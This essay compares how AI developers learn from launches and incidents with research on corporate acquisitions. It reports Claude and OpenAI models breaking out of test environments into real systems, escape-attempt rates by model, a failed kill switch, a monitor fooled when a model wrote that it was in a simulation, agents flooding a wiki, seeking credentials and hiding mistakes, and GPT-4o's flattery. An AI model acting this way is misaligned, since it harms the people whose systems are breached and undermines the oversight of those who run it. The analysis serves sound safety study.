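Anthropic concluded in the August report that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July 2026. Its definition of misalignment, as Mowshowitz quotes it, covers any process inside a model that could affect the model's output and that either conflicts with the principles Anthropic has written for its models or would be considered unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable by a fully informed, reasonable person. Because the process doesn't have to be observable, a model could pass every test and still be misaligned, much as a bank's profits can rise after an acquisition that drove away its best loan officers.

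Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

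Their explanation implies that past launches are a poor guide to future ones. Limited capabilities may have protected AI developers much as a boom protects a firm with a bad plan. If earlier models couldn't have caused a catastrophe however badly their developers handled them, the absence of catastrophes doesn't show that the developers handled them well. That protection shrinks as models become more capable.

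The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Jurkovic and colleagues report that they changed none of their conclusions and that Anthropic redacted nothing.

METR had much more access when it reviewed a different part of the report, on the risk that AI could dangerously speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. Two organizations with much of the same evidence could still disagree about whether the models had crossed that threshold.

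Developers can rely less on tests before launch if they watch what a model does afterward. They often use a second AI model as a monitor, which reads the first one's actions and the reasoning text it produces while planning them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. In the technical paper behind that report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. Many monitoring techniques are also new, and AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that researchers don't yet understand their limits well.

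Models may also recognize when they are being tested. When AISI tested an early version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result. But if models do behave better when they suspect a test, their results will be biased in the same direction, and running more tests may not help. Studying more acquisitions, by contrast, averages out much of the noise in acquirers' share prices.

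Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Developers report results on alignment benchmarks, which are standard tests of whether a model behaves as intended, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training just taught the models to do well on them. The manager of an acquisition knows roughly what success would look like, even if the accounts show it poorly, whereas researchers studying loss of control are still working out what to measure.

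### The case for learning by release

OpenAI has long argued that developers learn to make AI safer by releasing it, an approach it calls iterative deployment. It reasons that a laboratory can't foresee all the useful and harmful things people will do with a model, so releasing gradually more capable models exposes problems while the stakes are still fairly low and gives society time to adapt. A developer that kept its work secret for years and then released a very powerful system would face all the surprises at once.

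In 2025 OpenAI wrote that if each AI system is one step in a continuous series, the best way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. Research on acquisitions supports this condition, since lessons transfer best between similar deals. It also suggests that iterative deployment would work badly when a new system differs greatly from the last. METR's finding that Mythos 5 was on trend fits OpenAI's picture, but a jump as large as the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview fits it less well. Developers can make the steps smaller by releasing models more often, but they then have less time between releases to find out what went wrong.

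A developer can also release a single model in stages. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, and watched for misuse before releasing the next. Developers now more often begin with a limited group of users. Suppose 10,000 people try a model before everyone else gets it. If a fault affects one user in 2,000, the chance that at least one of the 10,000 will encounter it is better than 99%. If it affects one in a million, the chance is about 1%. Staged release is therefore very good at finding common faults before they reach most users, but most of the rare ones will remain.

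A launch is also easier to reverse than an acquisition if the developer runs the model on its own servers. The developer can withdraw the model or add a safeguard within hours, while a bank that has merged a target's accounts and dismissed its managers can't easily undo either step. Developers that publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, lose this advantage because anyone can keep a copy.

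AI developers also have the advantage of written records. Zollo had to rely on bankers' memories of old deals, but Anthropic could search about 481 million transcripts of what its models had done to check whether they had broken into other systems. It found no further incidents of similar or worse severity. Developers can therefore return to an old event with a new question, which March and colleagues would presumably consider a way to learn more from a small sample.

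Outside organizations can also give different models the same test, while no acquirer can measure its deals on such a consistent scale. METR (2026) has estimated how long a software task Opus 4, 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6 can each complete, and AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems over about two years when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

Some of these tests show that safeguards are improving. AISI's specialists look for universal jailbreaks, which are general methods of getting a model to break its safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose about 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. They still found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested, and protection varied between companies. The result also doesn't show that experience of launches caused the improvement, since developers may have just spent more on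 safeguards. But the time needed to find a jailbreak is a clear, repeatable measure of improvement on one part of safety, and the acquisition research has no measure as good.

However, a developer can compare successive models on the same test only until they start to pass nearly all of it. METR's 38 tasks were too easy to establish an upper bound on what Mythos 5 could do, and METR said it would need more hard tasks to find one. Tests of capability are easier to repeat than tests of intentions. When METR (2026) evaluated Opus 5.5, it had access to the model over ten business days and used five tasks, mainly to judge whether the model could speed up AI research. It did not try to assess the model's alignment.

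Sharing results would give each developer more experience to learn from. Three developers with 20 clean launches each would have 60 between them, which would lower the upper limit on the rate of severe events from 14% to about 5%. But this works only if their models and safeguards are similar enough for one company's record to be evidence about another's launches. Cotra reports that researchers at AI companies read their competitors' safety reports, but that the reports rarely contain enough detail to be as helpful as they could be.

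Iterative deployment also can't help with harm that happens before a launch. In the August report, Anthropic judged that misaligned models were more likely to cause catastrophic harm when used by its own staff, where a model may have access to the company's code and research, than when used by customers. It was already using one model internally, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that it did not plan to release. The main risk from such a model begins when employees start to use it, and there is no public launch to learn from.

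## What AI developers write down after launches and incidents

A developer can learn from an internal fault, as well as from a public launch, if somebody works out what went wrong and writes it down. Acquirers keep their manuals private, so Zollo could only count each bank's written tools. AI developers publish some of what they write, so outsiders can also judge the content.

### Four kinds of document

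| Document | When developers write it | Purpose | Nearest equivalent in acquisitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | At a launch | To report how a model did in tests | Due diligence report on a target |
| Safety framework | Ahead of launches in general | To set out which risks call for extra safeguards | Integration manual |
| Incident review | After something goes wrong | To explain the event and what will change | Post-mortem on a deal |
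| Safety case | Before a particular training run or launch | To argue from evidence that going ahead is safe enough | Written check that the manual fits this target |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a typical safety framework. If a model's dangerous abilities reach a "High" threshold, OpenAI will not release it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. If they reach "Critical", the framework also requires safeguards during development. A group of senior staff recommends what to do, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found thresholds of this kind in nine companies' policies, though the policies differ considerably in other ways.

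Safety cases are common in aviation and nuclear power but new to AI. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behavior that is hard to foresee.

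Of these documents, only the incident review is written in response to an event. A developer that writes good reviews will still repeat its mistakes unless it carries the lessons into the other documents, for example by including a new test in the next system card.

### Five questions from the acquisition research

The research on acquisitions suggests five questions to ask about any of these documents. Nobody has tested whether AI developers with better answers to these questions have safer launches.

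1. Did the writers measure the outcome? Most of the acquirers in Zollo's survey did not do so consistently.
2. Did they name a cause and give evidence for it? Zollo and Winter expect much of the benefit of writing to come from this work.
3. Did they state when the lesson applies? The imaginary bank with a 60-day conversion rule did not.
4. Do they revise the document after each new event?
5. Does anyone check that the lesson fits before using it again? Heimeriks and colleagues found that successful acquirers had regular ways of doing this.

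### OpenAI's flattering update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A fuller review published on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the update had combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked helpful by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. Harm that appears only when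 changes are combined is difficult to trace because there are so many combinations to test. Testing five changes separately takes five tests, but testing every combination of two or more takes another 26.

The review also explains OpenAI's decision to launch. The company's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable results. No launch test measured flattery, even though OpenAI already had a written rule against it. Fortune (2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who pointed out that the company's Model Spec, its description of how its models should behave, had an entire section on the subject.

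OpenAI promised to add a test for flattery, to let behavior problems block a launch even if testers' judgment was the only evidence, and to sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It seems to have kept at least the first promise. Its system card for GPT-5, launched that August, reported a flattery score of 0.052 for the main chat model, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). The May review gave no such figure, so readers can't tell from it how much worse the April update was than the version it replaced.

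A test for flattery doesn't catch other faults, and OpenAI again had a model misbehave in ways that its existing tests didn't cover. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed in new ways when staff began to use it. This time, though, OpenAI found the failures during limited internal use, paused access, and built new tests from them before restoring access. That fits what Echajari and Thomas say about abstraction. The more abstract lesson of 2025, to give a new model to a few people first and take their doubts seriously, was more useful for a very different model than the concrete lesson to test for flattery.

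### Three faults in running Claude

Between early August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Three faults in the systems that run the models were the cause. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the systems sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code into some answers, and chose lower-quality responses too often. The faults overlapped in time. Anthropic's status page, quoted in Willison (2025), dates one from August 5 to September 4 and another from August 26 to September 5.

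Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains why the company took so long to notice a decline in Claude's quality. The first complaints looked like normal variation in feedback, and Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August. Its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The faults also caused different symptoms on different hardware, which made the reports confusing. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that running one service on three hardware platforms is difficult. When complaints jumped on August 29, engineers did not at first connect them with a routine change that day in how the system spread requests across servers. The change had raised the share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misdirected from under 1% to 16% in the worst hour.

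Anthropic kept a running log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), and was still adding affected models to it on September 12. The final review gives dates, the share of requests affected and a separate cause for each fault. It could be much more definite about causes than OpenAI's account of its model's flattery because engineers can reproduce a software fault, repair it and see whether the symptom disappears. Anthropic promised to write more sensitive tests, run them continuously on the live service and build better tools for investigating complaints.

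One of the faults had a history going back to December 2024, when Anthropic found that its system sometimes dropped the most likely next word and engineers added a workaround. They removed the workaround in August 2025, believing they had fixed the underlying problem, and exposed a deeper fault that it had been hiding. A note on how to confirm that the workaround was no longer needed might have helped, although its writers could have listed only the dangers they knew about. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a similar fault has occurred since, because a slight fall in quality looks like ordinary variation to any one user.

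### Claude's break-ins during tests

In 2026 Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left an outside firm's test environment open to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, described the three incidents known at the time. Anthropic judged them closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had mostly taken the real systems for part of the exercise. The newest of the three models had stopped when it recognized that its target was real. Anthropic found this encouraging but warned that three incidents were too few to support a firm conclusion.

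In September Anthropic withdrew much of that diagnosis. Its researchers had restarted the models from points partway through the incidents, changed the evidence they saw and compared the models' next actions. Stronger evidence that the surroundings were real had little effect on Mythos 5, which stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models were biased in their reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and reckless, willing to risk harm to finish the task. The newest model's decision to stop, which had seemed encouraging in July, may have been luck, because it continued the attack in most runs when researchers restarted it.

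The reruns had overturned a conclusion based on a single case. Anthropic also admitted that it should not have used Claude's statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed, and explained that its wish to disclose quickly had limited its first analysis. A company that acted only on the July report would have sealed its test environments and seen less reason to change how it trained its models.

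Anthropic found no single root cause, but it identified a decision it regrets. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One included early exercises that reward a model for accepting that it can't finish a task within the rules. The other omitted them and did slightly worse in alignment tests, though the difference was within the normal variation between runs. Anthropic released the second version, which employees found much more usable. In a later experiment, models were scored for biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). A version with more of these exercises averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

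Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes many of the practical changes. The company paused its cybersecurity tests and added a monitor that blocks attempts to leave a test environment. It asked outside testers to confirm before every test that the environment has no unintended connection, check that the task is solvable, and tell the model which systems it may touch. It also asked them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," which still apply if someone leaves a connection open by mistake. The statement "You do not have internet access" would be false in that case.

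Anthropic tested eight models in simulations to see whether the behavior would recur. The table shows the share of runs in which each model did something severely harmful in a hacking exercise, and the share in which it tried to escape its test environment during other kinds of work.

| Model | Severe harm in hacking exercise | Tried to leave test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
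| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 on both measures, but worse than Opus 4.6 and 4.7 in the hacking exercise. Mythos 5 was an unusually bad model, so some of the improvement after it may be regression to the mean. The second column is stronger evidence of improvement, because the rates fall across most of the series. Anthropic is cautious about both sets of results because the tests are simulations, and a model that recognizes this might act differently in the real world.

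Anthropic also checked whether its safeguards would have caught the original incidents. One monitor, which reviews records after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model had written that it was in a simulation, which misled the monitor. When researchers hid the model's reasoning from the monitor, the share flagged rose to about 50%.

### OpenAI's pauses and new reviews

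OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes the company's current controls. It is closer to a safety framework than an incident review, but two incidents shaped it.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got around the controls that isolated them during an internal cybersecurity test. They compromised parts of the company's research systems and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI stopped some of its research. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, strengthened the isolation of its research systems, and extended its monitoring. Staff were to pause any activity that set off a serious alarm unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

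On September 20 another research model reached the internet through a gap in the controls around its training environment. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the November document, the monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later. But it took two and a half hours to stop the job, even though the 30-minute rule had been in place for about a month. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed.

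A similar fault recurred within three months, after OpenAI had published its first set of fixes. It seems to have done much less damage, since the model had only sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI also noticed it sooner. In July, its security response began the day after an internal service became unstable and stopped. In September, the wider monitoring caught the problem within minutes, but OpenAI's ability to act on an alarm had improved more slowly than its detection.

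It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent barriers. 日本時事新聞 reports that by November, a central system could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The system works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function.

OpenAI now also divides a model's development into research, internal use and release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Reviewers assess the safeguards as well as the model, because a safeguard that works at one stage may not work at the next. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, since it can't yet count on alignment to prevent harm. Once employees use a model in their daily work, it can reach the internet and the company's source code, so isolation protects much less and the model's own behavior matters more. The bank's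 60-day rule lacked this kind of condition. A count of the models that failed a review would help outsiders judge how strict the reviews are.

### Comparing the answers

The table gives one reading of how the published accounts answer the five questions.

| Question | Flattering update | Faults in running Claude | Break-ins during tests | OpenAI's controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome measured? | Hardly | Yes | Yes, though partly in simulation | Mainly speed of response |
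| Cause named? | Tentatively | Yes | In part | Yes, for the September gap |
| Conditions stated? | Hardly | Hardly | Yes, for outside tests | Yes, by stage |
| Revised? | Yes, within days | Yes, as the investigation went on | Yes, with a new diagnosis | Yes, after September |
| Fit checked before reuse? | Approval promised at each launch | Continuous tests promised | Yes, before each outside test | Yes, between stages |

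Both 2026 accounts state conditions and check fit better than the 2025 accounts do. But there are only four cases, from two companies, and the difference could easily reflect the type of incident. A break-in at another organization attracts far more scrutiny than a flattering chatbot and gives a company more reason to write carefully.

Developers were most certain about causes when the fault was in ordinary software. When the fault came from what a model had learned, they could say which training choices had probably contributed, but not how much each one mattered. OpenAI and Anthropic both revised their first explanation of a model's behavior, OpenAI within days and Anthropic after several weeks. A competitor that relied only on the first explanation could have drawn the wrong lesson.

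### Do lessons pass between developers?

Anthropic learned from OpenAI's Hugging Face incident within days. OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21, 2026. Anthropic began searching its own test records on July 23 and found three incidents the next day. OpenAI's models had escaped by exploiting an unknown flaw, while Anthropic's had used a connection that was open all along. The search succeeded because Anthropic looked for any sign of unintended internet access, not just the flaw that OpenAI had described.

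OpenAI shared details of the incident publicly, and Anthropic later built a simplified simulation of it. None of the production models Anthropic tested carried out the attack, but a model that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on its tasks did so in 38% of runs. Developers can therefore test their own models in a simulation of a competitor's accident, while acquirers have no way to run a similar test on another firm's acquisition.

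Two other companies had similar incidents, bringing the number of developers affected to four. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Meta disclosed one, and The Indian Express reported in September 2026 that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies' systems. Anthropic's four incidents all happened before OpenAI published anything, so OpenAI's disclosure helped Anthropic find its mistakes but came too late to prevent them.

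There is less evidence that the lesson of the flattering update spread to other developers. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had been wrong to let users' approval outweigh a faint warning about a model's behavior. Anthropic later made a comparable choice with Mythos 5, when it gave employees' preference for one version more weight than a small drop in that version's alignment scores. Anthropic may have known OpenAI's lesson and decided that it didn't apply to a drop within normal variation. A warning that is obvious in a review can be hard to tell from noise before launch, and a developer that acted on every faint warning would launch very little.

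### What developers have to report

California and the European Union both require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to comply with both sets of rules.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to notify an appropriate authority. The EU's AI Act requires reports without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice adds deadlines. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, signatories have five days after becoming aware of a serious cybersecurity breach to report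 it, and 15 days for certain other serious harms.

These rules may be poorly suited to the incidents of 2026, several of which involved models still in testing. OpenAI's framework applies to released models and only in some cases to models in internal use. The rules also focus mainly on serious harm, so developers may not have to report near-misses, in which a model behaves strangely without hurting anyone.

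An example came to light in September 2026. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German software wiki and traced them to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and said neither it nor the field had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web objected that OpenAI had signed the EU code. Both are partly right, because the code sets a standard for serious incidents but offers less guidance on odd behavior whose importance nobody yet knows.

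Later that month, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary scheme that covers more of these cases. Any employee can propose an incident for disclosure. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases take longer. OpenAI launched the scheme with six reports on behavior such as hiding mistakes and seeking credentials without permission. The earliest incident dated from the previous October, so other developers could not learn from it for nearly a year.

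Reports to a government also don't automatically reach competitors. Starting in 2027, California's law requires the state to produce an annual summary that combines the reports and removes names. That may show which kinds of incident are common, but an engineer would need more detail to prevent the next one. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that it sets no deadlines. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, but Google and Meta, which had similar incidents to learn from and to share, did not.

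### What outsiders can't see

Public documents show only what companies choose or have to disclose, so the number of published incidents is a poor measure of safety. A company that published none would appear to have the best record. Suppose a developer has ten incidents one year and publishes 20% of them, then has five the next year and publishes 80%. The public count rises from two to four, although the real number has halved.

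Companies can also miss incidents that they want to find. In its first search, Anthropic overlooked a set of test records that included the fourth break-in, and it found those records only while gathering material for METR.

A published review does not prove that a developer changed its practices. OpenAI already had a written rule against flattery when it launched a model that flattered users. Anthropic reports that its automated monitors flagged some flawed training exercises in which a model could succeed by cheating, but that human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, and the exercises stayed in use longer than they should have. Developers can also let new rules lapse when following them becomes expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom says in The Next Web's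 *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* that market pressure will partly determine how long the effort lasts.

Outside investigators with access to a company's records could check some of this. METR's earlier review relied on a single report, but for its review of the break-ins, Anthropic has agreed to give it at least eight weeks, a wide range of transcripts, and permission to hear confidential information from employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes a similar plan to bring in METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. With enough access, an assessor could pick a promise from an old review, such as OpenAI's promise to let testers' doubts block a launch, and look up what happened the next time testers had doubts.
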